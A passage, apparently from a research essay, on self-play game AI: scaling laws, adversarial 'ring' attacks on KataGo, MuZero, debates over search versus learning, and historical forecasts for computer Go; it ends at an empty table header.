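The Hex results are the best evidence that researchers in the 1990s could have afforded a convincing demonstration of the method. Hex has no dice, and 9×9 Hex is far from trivial for people. But the figures cover only single successful runs. Jones used about 500 hours of graphics-card time to train all the networks, after preliminary work to choose their sizes, and could start from a published algorithm that was known to work. A researcher in 1996 would also have needed computing time for many failed attempts.

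### How strength grows with computation

Jones also measured how far search can replace training. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to be equally strong. For instance, if one network needs to search 300 positions per move, another with ten times the training needs only about 20. This trade-off holds until the search is down to a single position.

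Jones had expected search to need much less computing than training for the same gain in strength, since search has to solve only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. But search has to start again at every move, and training happens only once. The exchange rate also shows why a large search could not have made up for a badly undertrained network. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used 270,000 times as much computing as the 32 nodes could do in a year. If the rate held over such a range, making up that difference would take over two million times as much search per move.

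The relation between computation and strength is not the same in every game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained small networks with AlphaZero's method on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate part of the board after each move. If two programs have used $C_1$ and $C_2$ operations, each with the best network size for its budget, the first has an expected score of

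$$\frac{1}{1 + (C_2/C_1)^{\alpha}}$$

In both games, $\alpha$ was 0.55. A program with ten times as much training computation should therefore score 78%, a lead of 220 Elo points. Jones's results in Hex correspond to an $\alpha$ of about 1.3, so the same advantage should give a score of 95%. Neumann and Gros do not know why the figures differ so much. The games are different, and Jones varied the depth of the networks as well as their width.

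Neumann and Gros also worked out how large a network should be. Strength grew with the number of weights to the power of 0.88 when training was long enough, and with computation to the power of 0.55. Dividing the second exponent by the first gives the best network size for a given budget:

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,0.55/0.88} \approx C^{\,0.62}$$

With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore make the network about four times as large and use the rest for longer training. By this rule, DeepMind's networks were up to 100 times too small for the computation spent on them. AlphaGo Zero improved very little towards the end of its long run, which is consistent with its network being too small. Neumann and Gros warn that the rule may not apply to Go or chess, which are much larger games, or to convolutional networks. A smaller network also runs faster during play.

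By the same rule, cutting AlphaGo Zero's computation to one year on the 32 nodes would reduce the best network size by a factor of about 2,300, from 22.8 million weights to around 10,000. If AlphaGo Zero's network was 100 times too small, the best size would be closer to a million weights. The networks of the 1990s had between 500 and 24,000 weights, and most of them trained with much less than a year on the 32 nodes. They were therefore not obviously too small for the computation they used, even though they were far too small to play Go well.

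### Where the power laws break

A larger network does not always help. In Neumann and Gros (2024), *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, programs for checkers and Oware, an African board game in which players capture seeds, became stronger as their networks grew, but past a certain size they became weaker. Oware programs trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so the decline did not begin because the programs had reached perfect play.

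Neumann and Gros attribute the problem to how these games end. In checkers and Oware, players remove pieces from the board until hardly any are left, and many different games therefore end in the same few positions. These positions are very common in the training data, although a short search is enough to play them correctly. In Oware, the largest networks learned them better than small networks did, but became worse at the opening, which matters far more. The largest network of all first learned the early positions and then partly forgot them.

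The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Leaving late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem, and the evidence from checkers is less clear than the evidence from Oware. Go and chess should be less affected, because many arrangements of the pieces are usually still possible when their games end.

### Extrapolating down to the 1990s

These laws give widely different estimates of how strong AlphaZero's method would have been at Go on a 1990s computer, depending on which game's slope is used. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and used about three million times (10^6.5) as much computing as the 32 nodes could do in a year. With the slope from Hex, a program trained for a year on those nodes would be rated about 1,900, far below any version of AlphaGo. With the slope from Connect Four and Pentago, it would be rated about 3,750, the level of the version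 that beat Lee Sedol.

The higher figure is hard to believe, since KataGo's users needed about 100 times as much computation to train a network to strong amateur level. The lower figure may also be too optimistic, because the straight part of Jones's curves stops at a minimum amount of computation, which rises with the size of the board. Below that minimum, a network plays no better than at random. A year of computing on the 32 nodes might fall below the minimum for 19×19 Go.

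Extrapolation worked much better within a single game. Jones could predict results on large Hex boards from results on small ones, and the predictions improved with more board sizes. The estimates for 8×8 and 9×9 Hex fall within the range Jones measured, so they need no extrapolation. Comparable measurements for Go would have to start on small boards, with networks and amounts of computing like those of the 1990s.

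## Which weaknesses of self-play did the new systems keep?

With more computing, larger networks and better search, self-play programs became superhuman at Go. Their training was also more stable than researchers had feared. But a program that learns only from its own games can still misjudge positions that those games never reach, as researchers had worried earlier.

### Why self-play can go in circles

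A program that learns rock-paper-scissors by training against its latest version can go in circles. If that version plays rock, the program learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the program makes no progress. The cycle slows down if the program trains against all its earlier choices together. After one rock and one paper, paper is still the best reply to the mixture, and scissors becomes an equally good reply only after a second paper. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved a theorem which implies that, under this rule, the share of each move approaches one third, a mixture that no opponent can exploit.

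In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomize its moves and could make the same one each time a position arises. Imperfect players can still form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Neural networks can also forget, because weight changes that improve their play in new positions may worsen it in old ones.

### What may have kept AlphaGo Zero stable

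Several features of AlphaGo Zero's training work against cycles and forgetting. The search examines many replies to each move, so it rarely keeps favoring a move that works against only one of them. Noise makes the search try moves to which the network has come to give low probability. The 500,000 recent games stored for training can come from up to 20 different versions, which makes the training data somewhat like the mixture in rock-paper-scissors.

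The qualifying match for new networks, which has a threshold of 55% over 400 games, is a strict test of progress. Assuming no draws, a network as strong as its predecessor would pass only about 2% of the time, and one that was 35 Elo points stronger would pass about half the time. But the match is a poor test for cycles, because the new network faces only the current best one. In rock-paper-scissors, paper would replace rock, scissors would replace paper, and then rock would replace scissors.

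AlphaZero dropped the test and still learned well, with similar results when DeepMind repeated the training, so the test was not essential. It kept the search, the noise and a large store of games (one million in DeepMind's pseudocode). DeepMind did not publish experiments that removed these one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed. The Hex experiments give some evidence that search helps, since Expert Iteration improved more steadily than a policy gradient from the same starting point.

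The smooth rating curves are also limited evidence. They come from matches among related programs, and such matches can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share.

### Programs trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such mistakes in KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they froze KataGo's weights and trained a second program solely to beat it. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the program itself would. The attacking program's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

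Wang and colleagues' first successful attack on KataGo exploited a scoring rule. The attacking program left a few stones in KataGo's territory that human players would agree were dead. KataGo passed and the game ended, but the stones still counted under the strict rules used for computer play, so KataGo lost. Many Go players thought this was a technicality. The researchers then modified KataGo so that it would not pass too early, and trained a new attacker.

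The new program lets KataGo surround one of its groups with a connected ring of stones. The program then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually wins the game. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. An amateur would normally notice the danger in time.

This attack won all 1,000 games against KataGo's raw network, and more than 97% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, a superhuman setting. KataGo still lost 72% of the games with 10 million simulations per move, so searching over 2,000 times as much helped far less than it would against an ordinary opponent. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

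The attacking program beats KataGo but is bad at Go in general. Amateurs can beat it, even though KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally. A single rating scale cannot represent these results because they form a circle.

People could also copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, according to Choi in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, as well as a KataGo-based program on a public server to which he had given nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The attacking program won only about 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. Several programs evidently shared the weakness, but exploiting it required some adaptation.

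A human could use the attacker's plan to beat programs that the attacker had never played, and the programs missed a danger that amateurs can see. The attacker's training method explains neither fact, though it is fair to object that any player might lose to an opponent who could freeze them and practise against them for millions of games. No one can run that experiment on a person.

### Why self-play did not find the mistake

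During self-play, KataGo plays both sides with the same value function. To attack a ring, one side would have to play toward a position that this function rates as almost lost. The search gives such lines few visits, so the games contain few rings under attack and the network gets little training data that would correct its evaluation of them.

Random noise rarely leads self-play to the attack, because the attack takes many consecutive moves. If a plan needs ten moves that look bad, and noise produces each with a probability of 1%, the whole plan appears on average once in $10^{20}$ games. Self-play therefore leaves the value function "coherently flawed", the problem Galperin warned about in 1994.

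Groups of stones that form a ring may be especially hard for a network to judge. David Wu suggested that the network judges a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information returns to where it started, so the network might count the same free points or eyes twice.

KataGo also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with rings. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and added two stones that did not change the right move. In 58% of the games, they found a position where the added stones made KataGo play a losing move when it used 50 simulations per move. KataGo normally searches much more than that, so this result is weaker evidence than the ring attack about how it plays at full strength.

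### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began adding positions with threatened rings to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo against an attacker, train a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeat the cycle nine times. The other was to replace the convolutional network with a transformer and train it from scratch through self-play.

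| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% |

The percentages are not a ranking of the defences, because each defence faced a different attacker. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo had learned to recognise particular versions of the threat without learning the general rule, which a person can grasp from one example.

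The transformer's failure suggests that convolution is not the main cause, though a transformer might learn the same faulty way of judging rings. More computing had not solved the problem either, since the attacked version of KataGo had trained with far more of it than the superhuman version of 2019. A secure Go program may still be possible, but these results show that it requires more than high average strength, even in a game with simple rules and unlimited practice.

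### The 2026 match between Shin Jinseo and KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game handicap series against KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the handicap from its headline and describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had done so in 2023.

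Shin started each game with two stones on the board. *2점 깔고 도전합니다* (이, 2026), a preview of the match, quotes Shin as saying that beating current programs on even terms was impossible. Shin expected to be the favourite with three stones and thought two would make a real contest. The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that the organisers stopped KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020.

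The two handicap stones were worth about 18.5 points, and a computer estimate put Shin's chance of winning at 99% at the start. Shin still lost the first game, resigning after 245 moves. According to the technology site IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), KataGo surprised Shin in the opening, the estimate began to fall after move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102.

In the second game, Shin chose a long standard sequence that filled almost a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. The estimate dropped to 89% during a fight in the centre, but Shin won by 4.5 points. In the third game, both sides mainly competed for territory, without such a fight, and Shin won by 11.5 points, as the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* reports.

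The 99% was misleading because a self-taught program's value function estimates the result of a game between two players like the program itself. KataGo would almost never waste an 18.5-point lead against an equal opponent, but even the best human might.

Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. A player with a 25% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of three about 16% of the time. The series suggests that a two-stone handicap made the contest roughly even under these time limits, but it gives no reason to think that people have caught up in games without a handicap.

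Shin's wins also did not depend on the ring attack. Shin took two stones and won fairly normal games by protecting that lead, so those results reflect KataGo's general strength. Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones, a huge lead, and won by exploiting one mistake, so those results reflect its worst weakness. The two handicaps are eleven stones apart, although the programs' settings and the playing conditions were different.

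### What self-play needs, and what MuZero changed

AlphaZero needs the exact rules, a clear result that a computer can determine, and games that take little enough computation to play by the million. Board games meet all these requirements, as backgammon did in the 1990s. Later systems have relaxed some of these requirements.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, searches without being given the rules for what happens after a move. It learns three functions:

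$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions, into a list of numbers $s^0$. For each move $a^k$ in the search, $g$ predicts the next list $s^k$ and any immediate reward $r^k$. The function $f$ gives move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The tree search works as before, except that it moves between these lists instead of real positions.

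MuZero trains the functions by starting from a position in a stored game and following the next five moves that were actually played. At each step it compares its predictions with the search probabilities, the result and the rewards from that game. It never has to reconstruct the board, so the lists need to contain only what helps predict these quantities. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and broke the record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

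MuZero can search without being given the rules, but it still needs a simulator for training. The real game determines which moves are legal in the current position, what happens after each move and who wins. MuZero also needs a great deal of experience, using 20 billion frames for each Atari game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues reduced this to about two hours per game with a modified version, EfficientZero. Its median score over 26 games was slightly above the human benchmark, though well below what MuZero achieved with far more training. Atari games have no opponent, so this saving may not carry over fully to self-play.

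Programs for poker, Stratego and Generals.io also work without both players seeing the whole position. Cycles are a more serious danger in these games because good play often requires varying moves unpredictably, as in rock-paper-scissors. The programs still rely on an exact simulator, a clear winner and many games.

Self-play is also less reliable with more than two players. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy cannot lose on average to anyone if both players take each side equally often. No strategy has that guarantee in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained programs for a version without conversation. Self-play produced a superhuman program for a two-player variant. The program it produced for the seven-player game had a strategy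 incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, and did poorly when playing among them.

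## Were the earlier methods wrong in kind or only short of computing power?

Chess and Go also met the basic requirements of self-play in the 1990s, but it fell short in both games, for three possible reasons. The methods may have been sound but short of computing power. They may have been wrong in kind, so that more computing power would not have helped much. Or better algorithms may have existed as ideas that nobody could test, or that worked well only at a much larger scale.

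### What each explanation predicts

If the methods were only underpowered, the same algorithm should keep getting stronger with more computation until it plays very well. If they were wrong in kind, it should level off far below that. At first the two cases can look alike. Suppose $d$ is the number of times a researcher has multiplied the computation by ten, and the program's rating gain is one of these:

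$$R_{\text{underpowered}} = 300\,d, \qquad R_{\text{wrong in kind}} = 1200\,\big(1 - e^{-d/3.5}\big)$$

Suppose one invented curve gains 300 points with every tenfold increase in computing power, while another gains less each time. After one increase the total gains are 300 and 298 points, and after two they are 600 and 522. After eight, roughly the distance from TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero, they are 2,400 and 1,078. If progress followed curves like these, a researcher in 1995 with access to only one more tenfold increase would have learned almost nothing about which case applied.

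The answer also depends on what counts as the same algorithm. A network of fixed size eventually stops improving however many games it plays, because its weights can store only a limited amount. A fair test therefore has to let the network grow as the number of games increases. It seems reasonable to treat the learning rule and the way of choosing moves as the method, and the number of games and weights as scale. The layout of the network is partly method and partly scale.

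By that standard, the evidence is mixed. RLGO, the Go program that learned small patterns by TD learning, had nearly stopped improving after a million games, at a rating of about 1200. But its value function could represent anything larger than a 3×3 pattern only by adding patterns together, so the plateau is stronger evidence against the function than against TD learning. In chess, TreeStrap finished almost 1,100 rating points above KnightCap's TDLeaf with the same thinking time. The gap shows a fault in the older method, but a comparison at one computing budget can't show whether TDLeaf had stopped improving or was still learning slowly.

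The Generals.io program, trained with a plain policy gradient and no search, beat the best human players. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was almost as strong as the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, so a network can play Go at about professional level without looking ahead. It is still unknown whether TD learning alone could produce such a network. Nobody seems to have published a run of TD-Gammon's algorithm on full-size Go with a network and computing power comparable to AlphaGo Zero's.

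### Whether the idea or the computing came last

The third explanation depends on when each ingredient became affordable. In this table, "affordable" means that a well-funded laboratory could have used the ingredient for the task named. Several of the dates are estimates.

| Ingredient | First published | Affordable | What came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | 1980s | Early 1990s, for backgammon | Computing, by a few years |
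| Rollouts to choose moves during a game | 1990 (random games); 1994 (learned policy, short paper) and 1996 (full study) | Mid-1990s, for backgammon | Neither |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1994 for a small one; about 2014 for a deep one in Go | Computing |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | About 1996, for 9×9 Go | The idea |
| Learning from the whole search tree (TreeStrap) | 2009 | Late 1990s, for chess | The idea |
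| Training a network on its own searches | Proposed with rollouts in 1996; done with deep networks in 2017 | 1990s for 8×8 Hex; about 2017 for Go | The idea for Hex, both for Go |

The date for TreeStrap assumes that computers doubled in speed every two years. Meep took three and a half days to find good weights in 2009, so the same run would have taken about four months on a similar machine in 1999.

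Deep convolutional networks fit the third explanation best. Researchers had the idea and tried it on Go, but waited two decades for hardware that could train a large version. Plaat puts the turning point at 2013, when graphics processors allowed a neural network to learn Atari games from the screen.

Tree search is the opposite case, since the hardware was ready before the algorithm. Plaat suggests that the algorithm took so long partly because game programmers had learned since the 1950s to make their programs try every move, as a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search deliberately leaves moves out. More computing power in 1996 would not have removed the habit of trying every move, though it might have made experiments with random games faster and so more common.

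### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that TD-Gammon and AlphaZero share one design. Both train a value function before the match. During play, they look ahead and use that function to evaluate the position at the end of each line of play. AlphaZero looks far ahead with a tree search, while the 1996 version of TD-Gammon looked a move or two ahead and extended the lines with rollouts. Engineers have long used a similar design, called model predictive control, to run chemical plants.

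Bertsekas explains why lookahead helps so much by comparing it with Newton's method for solving equations. The method starts with a guess, replaces the curve with its tangent at that point and solves the easier equation for the tangent. If the guess is good, each step roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.1 might become 0.01 and then 0.0001.

In a game, the equation to solve sets the value of a position equal to the value of the best position a player can reach from it. Choosing the best move makes the equation curved. Fixing the policy removes that choice and makes the equation a straight line, like the tangent in Newton's method. Looking one move ahead with an imperfect value function determines such a policy, and the policy's true value is the result of one Newton step from the imperfect function.

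Bertsekas illustrates this with a simple control problem. For a version with easy numbers, suppose the task is to bring a number $x$ to zero. Each step adds some $u$ to $x$ and costs $x^2 + u^2$. The lowest possible total cost is about $1.618\,x^2$, but suppose the trained estimate is $2x^2$, which is 24% too high. One-step lookahead chooses the $u$ that minimises

$$x^2 + u^2 + 2(x+u)^2$$

The answer is $u = -\tfrac{2}{3}x$, so each step leaves a third of the previous number. Following this rule to the end gives a total cost of $1.625\,x^2$, only 0.4% above the minimum, even though the estimate behind the rule was off by a quarter.

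This fails if the estimate is bad enough. If the estimate is zero everywhere, one-step lookahead gives $u = 0$, so the number never changes and the cost grows forever. Two-step lookahead from the same estimate gives $u = -\tfrac{1}{2}x$, and the total cost is within 3% of the minimum. Longer lookahead therefore allows a Newton step to work from a wider range of value functions.

Bertsekas concludes that the online step mostly determines how well a program plays and that offline training is secondary. Some game results support this. In the 1996 backgammon experiments, rollouts raised a beginner-level player to the level of TD-Gammon playing without lookahead. Search added over 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's raw network.

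But in Go, the quality of the network mattered too much to call it secondary. When DeepMind gave four networks the same search and the same thinking time, the best and worst were about 1,200 Elo points apart. Very long searches usually did not protect KataGo against the ring attack, because its value function evaluated rings incorrectly. In backgammon, a random player with rollouts made larger errors than a beginner-level player without them.

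Chang (2021), in *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes*, raises a related objection to Bertsekas's earlier work. Newton's method works well from a good starting point, but there is no general rule for finding one, and nobody can tell how far a value function is from perfect when the perfect one is unknown. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that rollouts with a better base player produce a better final player. Chang therefore regards the case for rollouts, including AlphaZero's success, as mainly experimental. The experimental evidence that better base players produce better final players is encouraging, because all six base players in Tesauro and Galperin's test positions ranked in the same order with rollouts as without.

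The shared design also doesn't explain why chess and Go were harder than backgammon. NeuroChess fits Bertsekas's description too, since it had a trained value function and looked two plies ahead, but it was still weak. The argument does establish that the basic division between a trained evaluation and lookahead was sound in the 1990s. The programs that failed had a poor starting point, too little lookahead or both.

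### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, because computers don't get much faster during a typical research project. Over a longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and programs based on search and learning overtake those based on human knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go 20 years later.

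Sutton's argument seems to imply that the old methods only lacked computing power, but the self-play researchers of the 1990s don't fit it neatly. They were already using learning, one of his two general methods, and often his own version of it. In Go, they used learning in place of search. According to Sutton, such efforts to avoid search proved irrelevant once others applied search "effectively at scale". But alpha-beta search was just as general as Monte Carlo tree search and could also use faster computers, yet it never worked well in Go, so someone had to invent a different search method before scale could help.

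Sutton's account does fit the history of handcrafted features. TD-Gammon needed them to get beyond an intermediate level, and AlphaGo Zero didn't use them. KataGo's Go-specific techniques reduced the computation needed for training, but this is consistent with the account because Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short run. He doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, but for someone working on Go in 1995, it would have lasted more than 20 years. Adding knowledge was therefore a sensible choice for anyone who wanted a stronger program that decade.

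### Marcus's reply about built-in structure

The psychologist Gary Marcus had attacked the idea that AlphaGo Zero learned from a blank slate before Sutton's essay appeared. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes what a mind or program can do as

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. For a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be little more than a rule for adjusting weights. DeepMind's programmers supplied the tree search, the convolutional layers, the board and the rules. They also decided to use the symmetries of Go in AlphaGo Zero and to leave them out for chess. Marcus thinks the success shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

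Marcus's four variables make a useful comparison with the plain Go network of 1994:

| | Plain Go network | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms ($a$) | TD learning, one-ply choice of moves | Policy iteration with tree search |
| Representations ($r$) | List of board points | Grid with convolution, search tree |
| Knowledge ($k$) | Rules | Rules and symmetries |
| Experience ($e$) | 659,000 games on a 9×9 board | 4.9 million games on a 19×19 board |

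Built-in knowledge of Go hardly changed, while the algorithms and representations changed a lot. AlphaGo Zero was mostly given a way to look ahead and represent the board. This supports Marcus and counts against the idea that the old network merely lacked computing power. It also goes against the 1996 advice of Kaelbling and colleagues, if "knowledge" means guidance on how to play well.

However, Marcus's formula has no variable for computing power. AlphaGo Zero played about seven times as many games as the plain network but used over a billion times as much computation. A bigger network and a longer search change how much a program learns from each game, but neither counts as knowledge or experience. We therefore can't use Marcus's argument to judge how well the right structure would have worked on the computers of the 1990s. One hint is that the structured Go network of 1994, which used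 convolution, learned much faster than the plain one but remained weak.

Marcus thought that a system that could play both Atari and board games would probably need a broader set of built-in machinery than DeepMind had used for either. In 2020, MuZero played both using tree search with a learned model of the game. Marcus had also thought tree search was of little value in Atari games, but MuZero used it to break the record there. He seems to have been right that tree search is important, but wrong about how much else a more general program would need.

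Results from games with hidden information are mixed. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, has a second network that estimates which piece is which, so its search can focus on plausible arrangements. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) describes this as its key advantage. Marcus expected other games to require this kind of special structure, although Ataraxos learned the estimates. The Generals.io program succeeded with much less special structure.

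### The training loop, and how researchers look back on it

DeepMind's papers emphasise the training loop of AlphaGo Zero. The comparison with a policy gradient method in Hex supports that emphasis, but both methods used a deep network. The training loop was one of several large improvements.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton have since put more weight on where the training data come from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that an AI system can go far beyond people only if its data improve as it gets stronger, and a fixed collection of human examples can't improve in this way. They list backgammon, Go, chess and Stratego together as successes of self-play, and describe AlphaZero's ability to benefit from larger networks, more games and longer thinking as "potentially unlimited".

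Their account treats TD-Gammon as an early member of the same family, not a method of the wrong kind. But every self-play program of the 1990s also had training data that improved with the player, so such data can't explain why the later programs were stronger. In AlphaGo Zero, search produced better training moves than the network would have chosen on its own at the time. The phrase "potentially unlimited" also goes beyond the evidence, because the largest Oware networks became weaker and KataGo still had trouble with rings of stones after far more training than it needed to become superhuman.

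In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean, who teaches AlphaGo in a course at Cornell, calls the original program's parts fairly standard: learning from examples, a basic policy gradient, a least-squares fit for the value network, and a tree search that Go programs already used. AlphaGo's developers combined them at a very large scale and with careful engineering. Her account is close to the third explanation, although the tree search did not exist in the 1990s.

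Dean also writes that Go's only technical problem is scale. A game has about 150 moves with 250 choices each, which gives around $10^{360}$ lines of play, over $10^{200}$ times as many as in chess. But the size of a game is not the same as a shortage of computing power. No computer can search all of chess either, yet alpha-beta programs played it very well because a rough count of the pieces is a decent evaluation. Go had no such simple way to evaluate a position, so judging positions was as much of a problem as the number of them.

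Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, rejects the view that it won by sheer computing power. As 新浪科技's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) reports, Graepel's main example is move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished the commentators. The policy network gave a human player only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it, and the search found that it led to a better result. Graepel thinks neither the network nor the search would have been enough alone. (He has since founded a company to develop a new approach to machine reasoning, so the argument also serves a commercial interest.)

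Graepel is right that AlphaGo was not a larger version of the program that beat Kasparov, which examined 200 million positions per second using rules that people had written. But computing power still mattered, because AlphaGo used it to train large networks and to judge positions with them. Those judgements helped the search identify move 37 as a good move.

### Where the positions really conflict

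Much of the disagreement arises because Bertsekas, Dean and Sutton are answering different questions. Bertsekas explains why a trained program plays better when it looks ahead, Dean asks how original AlphaGo was, and Sutton asks which research strategies succeed over several decades. All three can be right about AlphaZero and still disagree about what was wrong with NeuroChess.

Sutton and Marcus agree on most of the facts. Sutton counts search as a general method and accepts convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks keep, while Marcus counts both as built-in structure. They disagree about what to do next. Marcus wants researchers to consider building in representations of objects, places and causes, whereas Sutton wants them to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects and symmetry. The results in Go partly support each of them. AlphaZero did well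 without using the board's rotational and reflective symmetries, but it kept convolution, which builds in the fact that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears.

Bertsekas treats training and play as two algorithms that people can design largely independently. DeepMind disagrees, and an experiment could settle the question. AlphaGo Zero trained on the same kind of search that it used in matches, so the strength of its value function came partly from earlier lookahead. To separate the effects of training and search, one could train its network with TD-Gammon's method, which evaluates each legal move once. That takes about 200 evaluations per move instead of 1,600, so the same amount of computation as the three-day run would be enough for nearly 40 million games.

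If the resulting network came close to AlphaGo Zero's raw network, the old learning method mainly lacked computing power. If it levelled off far below that but became superhuman once it could search during matches, Bertsekas would be right that training is secondary. If it remained weak even with search, the training loop was essential. A first version of this experiment would not need DeepMind's resources, because a full AlphaZero-style run on 9×9 Hex takes less than three hours on one consumer graphics card.

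## What does the episode teach about forecasting AI progress?

The weak results of the 1990s did not reveal whether self-play needed better methods or only more computing power. People still made forecasts for Go, and we can check how accurate they were.

### Forecasts for computer Go

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Two months later the astrophysicist and Go fan Piet Hut said in the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months.

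In the same article, David Fotland, who wrote the Go program *The Many Faces of Go*, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He thought a program had to play like a person, and had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic notions. The newspaper calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half per move to search seven moves ahead for each side. Hut and Fotland described the programs of 1997 accurately, but they wrongly assumed that future programs would need either much faster minimax search or much more handwritten knowledge.

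In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted a Go machine of world-champion level within a decade and argued that brute force would work after all. Alpha-beta search reduces the effective number of moves per turn to about its square root. Hsu expected a further trick, which drops a line if one side stays well ahead even after passing a turn, to reduce it to about the fourth root. A machine as fast as Deep Blue could then look 12 plies ahead in Go.

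The remaining problem was judging the positions at the end of each line, because a program has to work out which stones are safe before it can count territory. Hsu estimated that this would require searching between a thousand and a million extra positions for each one. Faster chips, many copies of them and ten years of hardware progress would together make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, which Hsu thought would be enough.

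AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years after Hsu's forecast, so his timing was good, but he had expected a different kind of program. He doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much, yet AlphaGo used them to win while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue had. A correct date is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understood the problem.

By 2014 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search and played like strong amateurs. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto had worked on game programs together at the University of Alberta. In *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, published in IEEE Spectrum, they wrote that progress had slowed in recent years, but they still expected programs to match the best players eventually. Schaeffer admitted that ten years earlier he had thought it would not happen in his lifetime.

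Schaeffer and colleagues were less hopeful about learning. They reported that neither reasoning from the rules nor self-play had worked well in a competition where programs receive only the rules of an unfamiliar game. Three years later, AlphaZero learned three games from their rules, though it trained for hours on thousands of chips for each one.

Rémi Coulom, the inventor of Monte Carlo tree search, guessed in 2014 that a program would need "maybe ten years" to win without a handicap, but added that he didn't like to make predictions. The 2016 paper on AlphaGo called the program's victory over a professional a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated this. But nobody had surveyed experts systematically, and some had expected the feat sooner. Michael Bowling, who led the development of a near-perfect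 poker program, predicted in early 2015 that it would take at most five years. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in program strength and estimated that it would happen in 2015.

| Year | Forecaster | Time until programs beat the best people | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
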